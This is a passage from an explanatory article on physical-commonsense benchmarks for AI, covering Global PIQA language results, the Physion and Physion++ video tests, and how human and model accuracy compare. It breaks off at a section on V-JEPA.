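| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 88.7% | 88.2% | 77.7% | 61.5% | 80.6% |
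| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 85.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 41.8% | 75.4% |

People averaged 95.1% in an informal test covering 12 of the languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in Western European languages but scored only 80.2% in Sub-Saharan African ones, which was still the best result there.

Results for some individual languages are even weaker than the regional averages. In seven languages, no model reached 80%. Ekpeye, which is spoken in Nigeria, had the lowest top score, at 60%. With only 100 items, that may be no better than chance, because if about 20 models all guessed, the best of them would typically get close to 60 right. Low scores are not confined to Africa and Asia, as the top score for Chakavian, a variety spoken in Croatia, was 74%.

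Scores have since risen, and by May 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led LLM Stats's *Global PIQA* leaderboard with 93.4%. The average score does not show whether an overall gain of 1.7 points comes from a few of the weakest languages or from small improvements in many.

### Physics, language or culture?

A model that answers 95% of the questions in Western European languages clearly has a lot of general knowledge about materials and tools. Water boils and cloth folds in much the same way in Nigeria as in France, so a lack of physical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the model's lower scores in other languages. It may not understand those languages well enough, or it may not know the local objects and customs.

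In the weakest languages, poor understanding of the language is probably the larger problem. Suppose that a model reads a language perfectly but knows nothing about the local culture. If 60% of the items are culturally specific, it has to guess on those, but it should get about 95% of the others right. Its score would be about 68%:

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68

The top scores for Ekpeye, Manipuri, Urhobo and Burushaski range from 60% to 66%, below even this pessimistic estimate. (The share of culturally specific items may differ between these languages, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

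Gemma 2 scored 41.8% in Sub-Saharan African languages, which is worse than guessing. A model that knew nothing about physics or local customs would still score near 50%. Gemma 2 more likely scored lower because its replies were often in a form that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong.

Research on Basque also suggests that language affects how well models do. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) introduces a set of short stories in standard Basque and a dialect. A model has to decide whether a story is plausible, find the part that makes it implausible, and identify the physical state responsible. Models had limited success identifying the physical state, especially in dialect. Dialect does not change how objects behave, so the extra difficulty presumably comes from the wording.

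Many of the questions also depend on culture. For example, *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026) contains 110 items, most of them about life in Sri Lanka. Someone who has never seen a particular cooking pot may not know how to use it, however well they understand heat and steam. *Global PIQA* defines physical commonsense broadly enough to include such knowledge of local objects, but a gap in that knowledge is weak evidence about a model's grasp of physics in general.

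To separate these causes, *Global PIQA* announced a second version with the same questions in every language. The plan was to write the items in English with as few cultural references as possible, translate them by machine and have the native speakers correct the translations. If a model does much worse on the Ekpeye version of a question than on the English one, local customs are unlikely to be the reason. If it does equally well on both but still fails the original Ekpeye items, missing cultural knowledge is the more likely explanation.

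## How does Physion compare machines with people?

Physion avoids the complications of language by using clips without words and always asking the same question. Bear and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at Stanford, MIT and the University of California San Diego, wanted people and machines to take the same test on the same videos. This lets the researchers compare which clips each gets wrong, as well as how many.

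### Eight scenarios and one question

Each clip is a 5- to 10-second video from ThreeDWorld, a program that simulates three-dimensional scenes and draws them realistically. The test set has 150 clips for each of eight scenarios.

| Scenario | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|
| Dominoes | Whether a chain of collisions keeps going, given how the objects stand |
| Support | Whether a stack of objects stays up |
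| Collide | Whether two objects' paths meet |
| Contain | Whether a hollow object, such as a bowl, holds another one |
| Drop | Where an object falls and bounces |
| Link | How far an object can move when it is attached to another, such as a ring on a post |
| Roll | How an object rolls or slides over a surface |
| Drape | How a cloth settles over other objects |

Every clip has a red object, the "agent", and a yellow one, the "patient". In most clips a third object, the "probe", starts moving and sets off everything else. The task, object contact prediction, is to say whether the agent and the patient will touch.

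Asking whether two objects will touch can test many kinds of physical prediction because the designers choose which objects to mark. If the agent is a block near the top of a tower and the patient is a mat beside the tower, they touch only if the tower falls the right way. If the agent is a ball rolling into a bowl and the patient lies beyond the bowl, they touch only if the bowl fails to hold the ball. The viewer has to foresee a different event in each case, but the answer is still yes or no.

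The question also works for very different kinds of models. Asking for an object's exact path would rule out models that don't represent separate objects, and people are bad at reconstructing paths. Scoring the quality of predicted video would rule out models that don't generate images, and would penalise errors that don't affect the outcome.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show when, where or how hard the objects touch, or what path they take, so a system can predict the wrong motion and still answer correctly. In *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, Wang, Jedoui and colleagues (2024) adapted seven of the scenarios, all but Drape, and asked some people whether the objects would touch and others where. They also fitted a simple model that used only the objects' positions, rotations, sizes, shapes and speeds in the last visible frame. It predicted fairly well whether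 the objects would touch, but not where, and it failed on scenarios it hadn't been trained on. So on familiar scenarios, a system can often answer Physion's question without predicting any motion.

Physion also has no liquids, squashy materials or jointed objects. Melnik and colleagues write that the benchmark's realistic videos and varied scenarios put the focus on "the physics rather than the reasoning". A successor, *Physion++* (2023), adds clips whose outcome depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction.

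### The human study

Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people online, 100 for each scenario, and paid them $4 each. Every participant judged all 150 clips from one scenario, half of which ended in contact.

Participants began with ten practice clips, each followed by the full video and the correct answer. In the test, they saw the first frame for two seconds, with the agent flashing red and the patient yellow. The video then ran for 1.5 seconds and disappeared. Participants then chose yes or no, and received no feedback until the end.

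The researchers excluded 112 people who gave the same answer more than 12 times in a row, alternated between yes and no for at least 24 clips, got fewer than four practice clips right, or were far slower or less accurate than the others. They set these rules in advance. Some of the rules remove low scorers directly, so the human average is probably slightly higher than it would be with everyone included.

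That average was 71%, according to the paper's main text, but the accuracies for the eight scenarios in its supplement average 75%. The paper does not explain the difference. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) obtained 74.2% from the published answers, so the true figure is probably closer to 75%. The difference is small, but it determines whether a model that scores 73% is more accurate than people.

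### Clips that fool most people

On 10% of the clips, no more than a third of the participants gave the right answer. That is worse than guessing, so most of them confidently expected the wrong outcome rather than just being unsure.

In many of these clips, an object is on the verge of falling, or something unlikely happens after the video stops. For example, a block close to the edge of a shelf might stay there in 18 of 20 almost identical scenes. A sensible viewer would predict that it will stay, but would be marked wrong if the clip showed one of the other two scenes. In other clips, something hides an important object.

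The published paper presents these clips as a discovery, but Bear and colleagues write in an earlier version that they included some on purpose. They reasoned that because nobody could predict the outcome from what is visible, a model that gets such clips right may be relying on a shortcut.

A study by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that near-ties explain many of people's errors. Like Battaglia and colleagues with their block towers, they ran a noisy physics engine repeatedly. They ran it 20 times per scene, with random errors in the objects' positions, angles and masses and in the force of each collision. The engine's prediction for each scene was the share of runs that ended in contact. In the shelf example, most runs would leave the block where it was, as most people expect. The engine's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.87, more strongly than the true outcomes did.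 The engine was also about as accurate as people (83% against 81%).

This makes 71%, or 75%, a poor ceiling. It is the average person's score, and a majority vote would do better. More than two-thirds of participants were right on 68% of the clips, and 22% fell between these and the 10% that were hard. If the majority was right on about half of that 22%, a system that always gave the majority's answer would score about 79% (68% + 11%). A perfect simulator with the exact starting state would score 100%.

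According to the Physion website, imperfect human performance is "a feature of our approach, not a bug", and a model that beats people may have picked up cues specific to the scenarios. That suspicion is reasonable, but a model could also beat the average person by seeing more precisely or making fewer careless mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to check which clips account for the extra correct answers. The gains are suspicious if they come from clips that nobody could predict from the video, but easy to explain if they come from clips that people usually get right.

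The human score also depends heavily on the choice of clips. In Physion, people found Roll the easiest scenario, scoring 88%, and Dominoes among the harder ones, scoring 69%. In Wang and colleagues' version, people did best on Dominoes, at 84%, and worst on Roll, at 74%. Those clips showed only 0.45 seconds of motion, and contact followed within two seconds or not at all. Physion's results therefore don't show that people understand rolling better than toppling.

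### How a model takes the test

A person can read the question, but most of the models in the 2021 study had no way to receive a question or give an answer. Bear and colleagues therefore treated each vision model as a chain of up to three parts:

1. An encoder turns each frame of the video into a list of numbers, the features.
2. A dynamics predictor uses the features of the visible frames to compute features for later, unseen frames.
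3. A readout turns the features into a yes or no.

The first two parts belong to the model, though the researchers added a predictor to models that lacked one. The readout is always an addition. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

P(contact) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researchers found the weights by freezing the rest of the model and fitting the readout on 1,000 clips per scenario, each labelled with its outcome. They kept the readout this simple to try to ensure that any physical knowledge comes from the model. But people saw only ten practice clips, and the 1,000 labelled clips come from the same generator as the test clips. A readout can learn from them what usually happens in a scenario, such as that fast balls tend to overshoot.

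The encoder and predictor learn from a separate set of 2,000 clips per scenario. The clips have no marked objects or outcome labels, so a model can learn how scenes unfold but can't train on the contact question. Bear and colleagues trained each model on all eight scenarios, on all but the tested one, and on only the tested one. They regard the first setup as the best test of general physical understanding. Comparing it with the other two shows whether a model can handle a new scenario and whether it gains from specialising.

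Physion also varied what the readout could use. In the "observed" condition, the readout received features from only the 1.5 seconds that people saw. In "observed plus simulated", it also received the predictor's features for the unseen part. Accuracy should rise if the predictor has learned anything useful about what happens next. In the "full" condition, the encoder processed the entire video, including the outcome. This tests whether the features are good enough to recognise contact that has already happened, rather than to predict it.

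### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different clips, so Bear and colleagues added two measures of similarity to people.

The first measure is the correlation, across clips, between the model's probability of contact and the share of people who answered yes. It is high when the model gives a high probability to clips where most people answered yes, a low one where most answered no, and one in between where people were split.

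The second, Cohen's kappa, compares the model's yes-or-no answers with those of one person at a time and then averages over people. It corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Suppose a model and a person agree on 105 of 150 clips, or 70%, and each answers yes half the time. By chance, both would answer yes on a quarter of the clips and no on another quarter, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If both answered yes 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of the clips by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06.

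The correction does not remove the effect of accuracy. Two systems that are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. If a person is right with probability h and a model with probability a, independently on every clip, and both say yes half the time, kappa comes to:

κ = (2h − 1)(2a − 1)

If a person is right 75% of the time, a model with 55% accuracy would have a kappa of 0.05 and a model with 75% accuracy a kappa of 0.25, even with no shared tendency to make the same mistakes. This effect accounts for some of a result that Bear and colleagues call striking, that more accurate models also made more human-like errors. A model's kappa has to be higher than the two accuracies alone would produce to show that the model errs like a person.

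For each measure, Physion also calculated how people compare with one another, and called the resulting range the "human zone". None of the 2021 models was fully inside it.

### The results of 2021

Bear and colleagues tested eight vision models. SVG predicts future video frames without dividing the scene into objects. OP3 and C-SWM are designed to favour separate representations of objects, but they are trained without labels identifying the objects. RPIN, which had done well on PHYRE, is trained with boxes drawn around the objects. The other four combine one of two encoders trained to recognise things in photographs, VGG-19 and the newer DeiT, with one of two simple predictors.

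The three remaining models, DPI, GNS and a variant of GNS, take their input directly from the simulator instead of from video. They receive the shape of every object as a cloud of points, or particles, with exact positions and speeds. A neural network passes information between nearby particles, computes where each will move next, and repeats this until the scene has played out. The models need no fitted readout, because the answer is yes if particles of the two marked objects end up close enough together. In the plain GNS, small errors built up until solid objects lost their shape, and sometimes their particles scattered and floated in mid-air. The variant corrects this by forcing each rigid object to move as one piece.

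| Accuracy | People | DPI, exact particles | DeiT, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 69.3% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| Support | 76.3% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Collide | 80.9% | 85.0% | 68.1% |
| Contain | 76.7% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Drop | 74.4% | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| Link | 64.3% | 65.7% | 59.2% |
| Roll | 88.3% | 78.9% | 61.6% |
| Drape | 67.8% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Average | 74.8% | 70.7% | 64.1% |

DeiT was the best of the vision models, and the others averaged between 52% and 62%. The particle models all averaged 70% or 71%.

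These figures seem to be averages over the three ways of training. GNS, for example, has 60.4% on Dominoes, with a range from 47.7% to 85.9%. Two scores at the bottom of that range and one at the top would average exactly 60.4%. Averaging would also explain why DPI is four points below people here, although Bear and colleagues report that it matched people overall when it trained on all eight scenarios. DPI did badly on Dominoes, Support and Drape when it had not trained on them, which lowers its average.

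The results give mixed support to Bear and colleagues' conclusion that vision models with separate representations of objects generally did better. Of the models with such representations, C-SWM averaged 58%, RPIN 61% and OP3 only 52%, compared with 56% for SVG, which lacks them. (The paper's text places OP3 slightly ahead of SVG, but its own table contradicts this.) The best vision models had encoders trained on photographs and do not explicitly divide a scene into objects. Good general-purpose vision seems to have helped at least as much as built-in object representations.

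The clearest negative result is that adding the predictors' simulated features to the observed ones made no detectable difference to the vision models' accuracy (p = 0.53, meaning that random variation alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). The predictors may still have helped during training by shaping what the encoders learned. But the vision models got their correct answers from the visible 1.5 seconds, and their predictions of the rest didn't help. Similarly, adding learned prediction to the agents trained on PHYRE improved their results on new puzzle designs little or not at all.

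Leaving a scenario out of training lowered the vision models' accuracy by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The models may have learned something general, or they may have learned little that mattered in training, with most of their accuracy coming from the readout and its labelled clips. Wang and colleagues' results make the second explanation more likely. When they trained newer vision models on six scenarios and tested them on the seventh, accuracy fell clearly, in many cases almost to chance.

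### Was perception the bottleneck?

Bear and colleagues split physical understanding into two problems: working out from a video what objects are there and where, and knowing how those objects will behave. The particle models skip the first problem, and they came close to people or matched them. Bear and colleagues reasoned that machines can therefore already learn how objects behave, and that the main obstacle is extracting a physical description of the scene from video.

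In the "full" condition, the encoders processed the whole video, including any contact, and accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. The vision models had averaged about 60%, so a rise of that size would still leave them wrong on roughly three clips in ten. A person who watched to the end would rarely make such a mistake. Noticing that two objects have touched requires no knowledge of physics, so the failure must lie in the features or in the readout, which may be too simple to find the relevant information in them.

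The comparison with people is less convincing because the particle models have information that no viewer has. They receive the exact position, speed and shape of every object, including surfaces that face away from the camera or lie behind something else. Bear and colleagues acknowledge this "enormous advantage", but it weakens their inference more than they allow. People make some of their errors because they can't see everything, so a particle model that only equals a person's score probably represents how objects behave less accurately than the person does.

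The size of the remaining error supports the same conclusion. The simulator computed every outcome from the scene's starting state, so exact knowledge of that state and of the physics would give 100% accuracy. The particle models were wrong on about 30% of the clips. Some of those clips are near-ties, in which the smallest inaccuracy reverses the outcome, and the models received only part of the simulator's state. Still, most of their errors must come from predicting the motion badly. Wang and colleagues' noisy engine, by contrast, had essentially correct physics and slightly wrong information, and it reproduced people's answers well. The particle models' answers were unrelated to people's on the hardest clips.

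Exact information also helped much more in some scenarios than in others. On Collide and Roll, DPI scored about 17 points higher than DeiT, so poor vision was clearly lowering DeiT's score a lot. On Support and Drape, DPI did worse than DeiT, even though it was given the exact position of everything. Part of this difference comes from how the figures are averaged, and DeiT had a readout fitted to labelled clips while DPI had none. Still, there is little sign that better vision alone would have solved the problem for stacks and cloth.

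*Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports another problem with the particle models' scores. In the particle data for Dominoes, Link, Support and Collide, the action tended to run from left to right. The videos vary the camera angle, but the particle data did not reflect this. When Han and colleagues rotated the test scenes about the vertical axis, which does not change the physics, GNS's accuracy on Dominoes fell from 78.6% to 53.3%, close to guessing. Its average over all eight scenarios fell from 72% to 65%, about the same as DeiT's.

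GNS had evidently learned how dominoes fall to the right. Training on rotated scenes was enough to fix this weakness. GNS then scored 74.7% on Dominoes and 70% on average, so most of its ability did not depend on direction.

Han and colleagues also built a better particle model, SGNN. Its design guarantees that if a scene turns about the vertical axis, the prediction turns with it, while gravity still points down. SGNN received the same kind of exact information as GNS and DPI, but it had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios and averaged 77%. On Dominoes it reached 89.1%, above people's 69.3%. All three models already had perfect perception, so SGNN's improvement came from a better model of motion, which means perception was not the only obstacle. SGNN still scored below people on Support (71.2%), Roll (84.2%) and Drape (60.6%).

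The two groups of models also differed in their training. The particle models learned from the true future position of every particle, while most of the vision models learned from unlabelled video. This more detailed training may explain part of the particle models' lead. A cleaner experiment would keep the model of motion fixed and change only its input, for instance by hiding particles the camera can't see or adding errors to particle positions. If accuracy then fell to the vision models' level, perception would be the likely cause of the vision models' failure.

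Wang, Gothoskar and colleagues (2025), in *From pixels to physics*, built a model that estimates from video where objects are and how uncertain each estimate is, then passes this uncertainty on to a physics simulation. On Physion's scenarios, the model captured both people's successes and their pattern of errors. This suggests that imperfect vision combined with roughly correct physics describes people's judgments well. Because the physics was built into the simulation, the result does not show that a machine can learn physics from video.

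The 2021 results therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Bear and colleagues drew. Poor perception held the vision models back, especially on collisions and rolling, but predicting motion was also unsolved, even for models given the exact position of every object. A 2026 reanalysis by Li and colleagues also fits the view that perception is only part of the difficulty. Properties visible before the cut-off did little to predict where newer video models and people disagreed, while features of the unseen outcome predicted these disagreements better.

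Anyone comparing later scores with those of 2021 also has to check which clips the researchers used. Version 1.5 of Physion has more realistic lighting and an additional indoor setting, but its download page lists only seven scenarios. The missing one is Drape, on which DPI had its lowest score.

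## Have later models and tests closed the gap that Physion found?

On Physion's original clips, the gap in average accuracy between models and people has almost closed. In 2026, Li and colleagues reported 73.2% for V-JEPA 2, a large video model, and 74.2% for people. But the model and people fail on different clips, and V-JEPA 2 is no better with dominoes or cloth than the best vision model of 2021. People average only about 60% on Physion++, a harder successor.

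### Properties that only motion reveals

Physion's viewers never have to work out how heavy or bouncy an object is. Tung, Ding and colleagues (2023) built Physion++ to test that ability. Its nine scenarios each depend on mass, friction, elasticity or deformability, and some include water or cloth. Viewers still predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one, but they have to infer the relevant property from how something moved earlier in the video.

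In one mass scenario, a row of dominoes stands on the floor, and one has a different texture. The row starts to fall, and the collision with the textured domino shows how heavy it is. A curtain then hides the scene while the simulator stands the dominoes up again. When the curtain opens, the row includes the textured domino and a red one, and a yellow mat lies on the floor.

Two clips can look identical at this moment but end differently. If the textured domino is light, it topples when struck, the chain continues and the red domino lands on the mat. If the textured domino is heavy, it stays upright and the red domino never falls.

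To make such pairs, Tung and colleagues fixed the arrangement and drew up to five random values for the property, until one led to contact and another did not. A viewer who answers from the matching frame alone has to give both clips the same answer, and so scores 50%. The test has 96 pairs for each property, or 768 clips in all.

Two hundred people judged 32 clips each and never saw both clips of a pair. Their 60% average is reliably above guessing, but it doesn't prove that they used the first part of the video. The objects move briefly after the matching frame, which may give clues, and nobody judged clips without the first part.

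### Did the models use the inference period?

Tung and colleagues ran that comparison on the models. They removed the opening frames that reveal the property, and in a third condition they extended the video to show the outcome.

| Accuracy on Physion++ | Inference period removed | Standard clip | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD, predicts video frames | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| DeiT, trained on photographs | 54.1% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
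| SlotFormer | 56.2% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| DPI, exact particles | 57.5% | 60.2% | 92.2% |
| People | – | about 60% | – |

The inference period made almost no difference to the video models. DeiT gained the most of all six models, at 1.3 percentage points, or about ten clips out of 768. Some of the models may not have beaten guessing. Scores from random guessing on the 192 clips for one property typically vary by three or four points. Tung and colleagues reported the best test result from each readout's training, and choosing the best of many results could produce 54% or 55% by chance.

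It is less clear that the models failed to infer the properties. Even with the outcome on screen, no video model got above 65.1%, so the readouts often missed a collision that had already happened. Each readout learned from only 192 labelled clips per property, compared with 1,000 per scenario in Physion, so the features could have contained information about mass that the readouts didn't learn to use. Tung and colleagues also trained four of the models to estimate the property as well as predict contact, but this barely changed the models' accuracy. They concluded that the networks had no access to the properties, but with so few labelled clips the result is only suggestive.

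DPI's accuracy on the mass clips rose from 60.1% without the inference period to 75.9% with it. According to the appendix, DPI received the true property values in the condition with the inference period and zeros in the other. The gain of about 16 points therefore measures the benefit of receiving the correct mass, although the main text suggests that DPI may have learned to infer it. Receiving the correct friction or elasticity did not help, and accuracy on those clips stayed between 52% and 55%. DPI also had every object's exact position, so the remaining problem on those clips was predicting the motion.

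### Why scores on the two versions of Physion don't mix

The project page also announces Physion v1.5, an update to the original dataset. It has improved rendering, a new indoor room, eight lighting environments, and new clips for training the readout and for testing. Researchers have typically tested on 1,000 of its clips from seven scenarios, whereas the original has 1,200 from eight. The page gives no human score for the new clips.

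The 300-million-parameter version of DINOv2, an image model, scored 72.2% on Physion v1.5 with a linear readout, but 66.9% on the original test with a more powerful one. Version 1.5 leaves out the Drape scenario, but that explains little of the difference, because removing Drape from the original average raises DINOv2's score by only 0.8 points. The rest must come from the new clips or from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Comparing a v1.5 score with the original human average could therefore overstate a model's performance relative to people by several points.

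Some papers use only part of v1.5, which makes comparison even harder. *VideoREPA* (2025) tests on only Roll and Contain, and *MiMaAlign* (2026) adds Link and Dominoes.

### Object slots

*SlotFormer*, which also played PHYRE by predicting how its object slots would change, was an early improvement in results on the original Physion. A readout designed for slots gives the answer to each Physion question. It scored 65.2% with slots from the visible frames only and 67.1% with the predicted slots added.

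The 1.9-point gain is small, but it seems to come from the predictions. Predicting five steps ahead added only 0.5 points, while ten or fifteen steps added the full 1.9. When the transformer was trained on true slots instead of its own earlier predictions, it was unprepared for its own errors, and the gain fell to 0.2. Better predictions therefore led to better answers, which was not true of the 2021 vision models as a group.

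### Counterfactual world modelling

A Stanford group that included several of Physion's creators trained a network on real-world videos to fill in a frame from the frames before it and a tenth of the frame's own patches (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*). To do this, the network has to infer from a few patches how everything has moved.

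They then altered the network's input and compared the results. When they shifted a few patches of a cup, the network redrew the whole cup in a new place, and they could identify the object as the region that moved together. To track a point, they made a tiny change to it in one frame and found where the change appeared in the next. They also identified the patches that helped the network most in reconstructing a frame. None of these methods required anyone to label objects or motion.

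A logistic regression took these results and the network's ordinary features as input. On v1.5, the larger of two networks scored 76.1%, and SGNN, the particle model that receives exact positions, scored 76.4%. VideoMAE, a standard video model of the same size as the larger network, scored 73.6%. With 1,000 test clips, the larger network's 2.5-point lead over VideoMAE could be partly due to chance.

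The smaller network's results show where the gain came from:

| Input to the readout | Accuracy on v1.5 |
|---|---|
| Features only | 73.6% |
| Plus the most informative patches | 74.4% |
| Plus the motion of points | 75.5% |
| Plus the outlines of objects | 75.9% |

All these additions describe the visible part of the video. The system did not predict the rest, so the 2.3-point gain came from describing the visible part better.

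### Large video encoders

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns by predicting the features of missing parts of videos instead of their pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce every visual detail. Li and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and DINOv2, which learns from still images. All three encoders had about 300 million parameters and received eight frames covering 1.5 seconds. The readout was a four-layer network that can learn which parts of the video to attend to.

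V-JEPA 2's 73.2% on the original Physion was well ahead of VideoMAEv2's 67.7% and DINOv2's 66.9%. Its results by scenario are less even:

| Accuracy on the original Physion | DeiT, 2021 | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | 68.1% | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Contain | 66.9% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Support | 68.7% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Roll | 61.6% | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Link | 59.2% | 75.6% | 63.8% |
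| Drop | 61.4% | 69.7% | 74.0% |
| Drape | 60.8% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Dominoes | 66.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than people on four scenarios and worse on four. Li and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the Roll results, because some of the clips are sensitive to how the scene is rendered. The comparison with DeiT is rough, since the two models had different readouts and training, but it shows no sign of progress on Dominoes or Drape.

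The near-tie in the averages depends on the clips that most people got wrong. On those clips, people averaged 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%, about what guessing would give. If they make up about a fifth of the test, as Li and colleagues' breakdown suggests, people scored about 85% on the rest and V-JEPA 2 about 79%. People therefore led by about six points on the clips whose outcomes they could usually predict.

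Li and colleagues instead emphasise that V-JEPA 2's majority answer over eight training runs of the readout differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while the majorities of two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the model and people, because the majorities of two groups of about 50 people will nearly always agree, even on clips where individuals often disagree. Li and colleagues also argue that the three encoders share a non-human strategy, since their errors overlap more with one another's than with people's. But any two encoders agreed on only 72% to 77% of clips, about the same as V-JEPA 2's 73.6% agreement with people.

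In a supplementary test, V-JEPA 2 reached 70.4% on Physion++, above the 2023 human average of 60%. The test used a different protocol, and Li and colleagues do not report a score without the inference period, so the result does not show that V-JEPA 2 inferred any hidden properties.

### Asking vision-language models directly

A vision-language model needs no readout because a tester can ask it whether the objects will touch. Venkatesh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4V four frames from each v1.5 clip, combined into one image, and it scored 52.9%. When the frames included any contact that occurred and GPT-4V only had to say whether the objects had touched, it scored 54.7%, so it had trouble interpreting the images even when it didn't have to predict anything.

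By August 2026, results on Physion++ were only a little better. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 384 clips of rigid objects. GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 51.6% and Qwen3-VL 49.0%. Models that could not take video received 16 frames, about one per second, which could easily miss a short collision. Unclear marking of the objects was not the main problem, since keeping the red and yellow markings visible throughout raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by only 2.6 points and lowered Qwen3-VL's by one point.

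GPT-5.5 got both clips right in 22.4% of the matched pairs, slightly less than the 22.9% of a random player. It was still evidently picking up something relevant to the hidden property from the motion, though only occasionally. Its two scores together imply that, out of 192 pairs, it got both clips right in 43, one right in 137 and neither right in 12. The correct answers within a pair always differ, so in those 137 pairs it gave both clips the same answer, failing to tell them apart. In the other 55 pairs it gave different answers and was right 43 times, compared with about 27 expected from guessing.

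Yang and colleagues' own system, PhysMind, uses Gemini 3 Flash to coordinate other programs that reconstruct the objects in three dimensions, track them, and fit masses, friction and bounciness to the observed motion. PhysMind then continues the motion with equations the researchers supplied. It scored 59.6%, eight percentage points more than Gemini 3 Flash alone, but it got only six more clips right than GPT-5.5.

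Nobody appears to have published Physion or Physion++ scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra. The closest substitute is *DominoBench* (2026), which tests models on chains of dominoes shown in still images. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the exact answer to 54% or 64% of 124 problems, depending on the test condition, and Gemini 4 Argon to 52% or 69%. When problems were paired, Fable got both right in 24% or 47% of cases, and Argon in 34% or 56%. These models evidently still have trouble with domino chains, but still images can't test whether they can infer a hidden mass from motion.

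There is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, a somewhat older model, uses motion. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) asked it physics questions about simulated videos. It scored 55.9% with the frames in order, 43.8% with the same frames shuffled and 36.7% with no frames. These percentages come from a mix of question types, so they can't be treated as Physion scores.

### Better perception, prediction or readouts?

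Better perception probably accounts for most of the progress on Physion. V-JEPA 2 beat the other two encoders by more than five points, and its features must account for the lead because all three had the same kind of readout. Counterfactual world modelling improved by describing visible motion more fully. Models have also become much better at detecting contact that has already happened. The 2021 vision models did this correctly on roughly 70% of clips, while Venkatesh and colleagues' network reached 89% on v1.5. That difference is probably too large for the change of dataset to explain.

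The evidence for better forward prediction is much weaker. SlotFormer's 1.9 points are the clearest measured gain. The encoders' training involved predicting missing parts of videos, which may have taught them something about how objects move. But neither V-JEPA 2 nor counterfactual world modelling had to compute the unseen outcome to get its score. The lack of progress on Dominoes, where the answer depends on a chain of future collisions, also suggests that prediction remains a weakness.

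More powerful readouts may also have contributed, though nobody has measured by how much on Physion. In *V-JEPA 2*, with an encoder of the size that Li and colleagues tested, a four-layer readout beat a single-layer one by an average of 1.4 points across six other tests of visual understanding. A powerful readout can also memorise its training clips. V-JEPA 2's readout was right on 90.6% of its training clips, 17 points more than on the test.

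Testing a readout on a scenario left out of its training makes it harder to succeed by learning patterns specific to that scenario. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports results with and without a left-out scenario for a video model that also learned from physical measurements over time. With a readout trained on all seven scenarios, the model had almost the same accuracy as a version trained further on video alone. When the readout was tested on a new scenario, the training on physical measurements raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

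## Do video models know which events are physically possible?

Physion tests whether a model can predict what will happen next. An older kind of test, borrowed from research on infants, checks only whether a model can tell if an event it has already seen was physically possible. In 2025, a video model called V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on such a test with simple scenes. On realistic scenes in which objects stay out of sight for longer, it did little better than guessing, while people were right 96% of the time.

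### Measuring surprise

In the violation-of-expectation method, infant researchers show a baby two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, and measure how long the baby looks at each. They treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. For a machine, researchers can use prediction error instead of looking time.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops, revealing the ball in the possible clip and an empty floor in the impossible one. The two clips are identical until the screen drops, so a model's prediction error is the same for both until then. After that, a model that has kept track of the ball will predict a ball, so its error will be larger on the impossible clip.

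A model might also get this pair right for a bad reason, such as predicting empty floors poorly. Test designers therefore add a second pair in which nothing rolls behind the screen. Now the empty floor is the possible ending and a ball is the impossible one. A model that always predicts the empty floor less accurately gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

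For V-JEPA, surprise at a given moment is the distance between the features it predicted for the coming frames and the features of the frames that actually came:

surprise = sum of |predicted feature − actual feature|

The tester repeats this along the whole clip and averages the results. The model gets a pair right if the impossible clip has the higher average. Vision-language models answer in words instead of predicting frames, so testers ask them whether a clip is possible, or which of two clips is impossible.

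Riochet and colleagues turned this method into a benchmark in *IntPhys* (2018). According to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020), the benchmark has 12,960 test clips in three blocks, which cover object permanence (things don't vanish), shape constancy and continuity (things don't jump from place to place). The 15,000 training clips show only possible events, so a system can't learn from labelled examples of impossible ones.

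Early systems did badly, especially when the impossible event happened out of sight. Melnik and colleagues report that the original baseline's error rate on object permanence was 33% for visible events and 50%, no better than guessing, for hidden ones. People also made mistakes when comparing pairs of videos, getting 15% of hidden permanence violations and 40% of hidden continuity violations wrong.

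### V-JEPA's result

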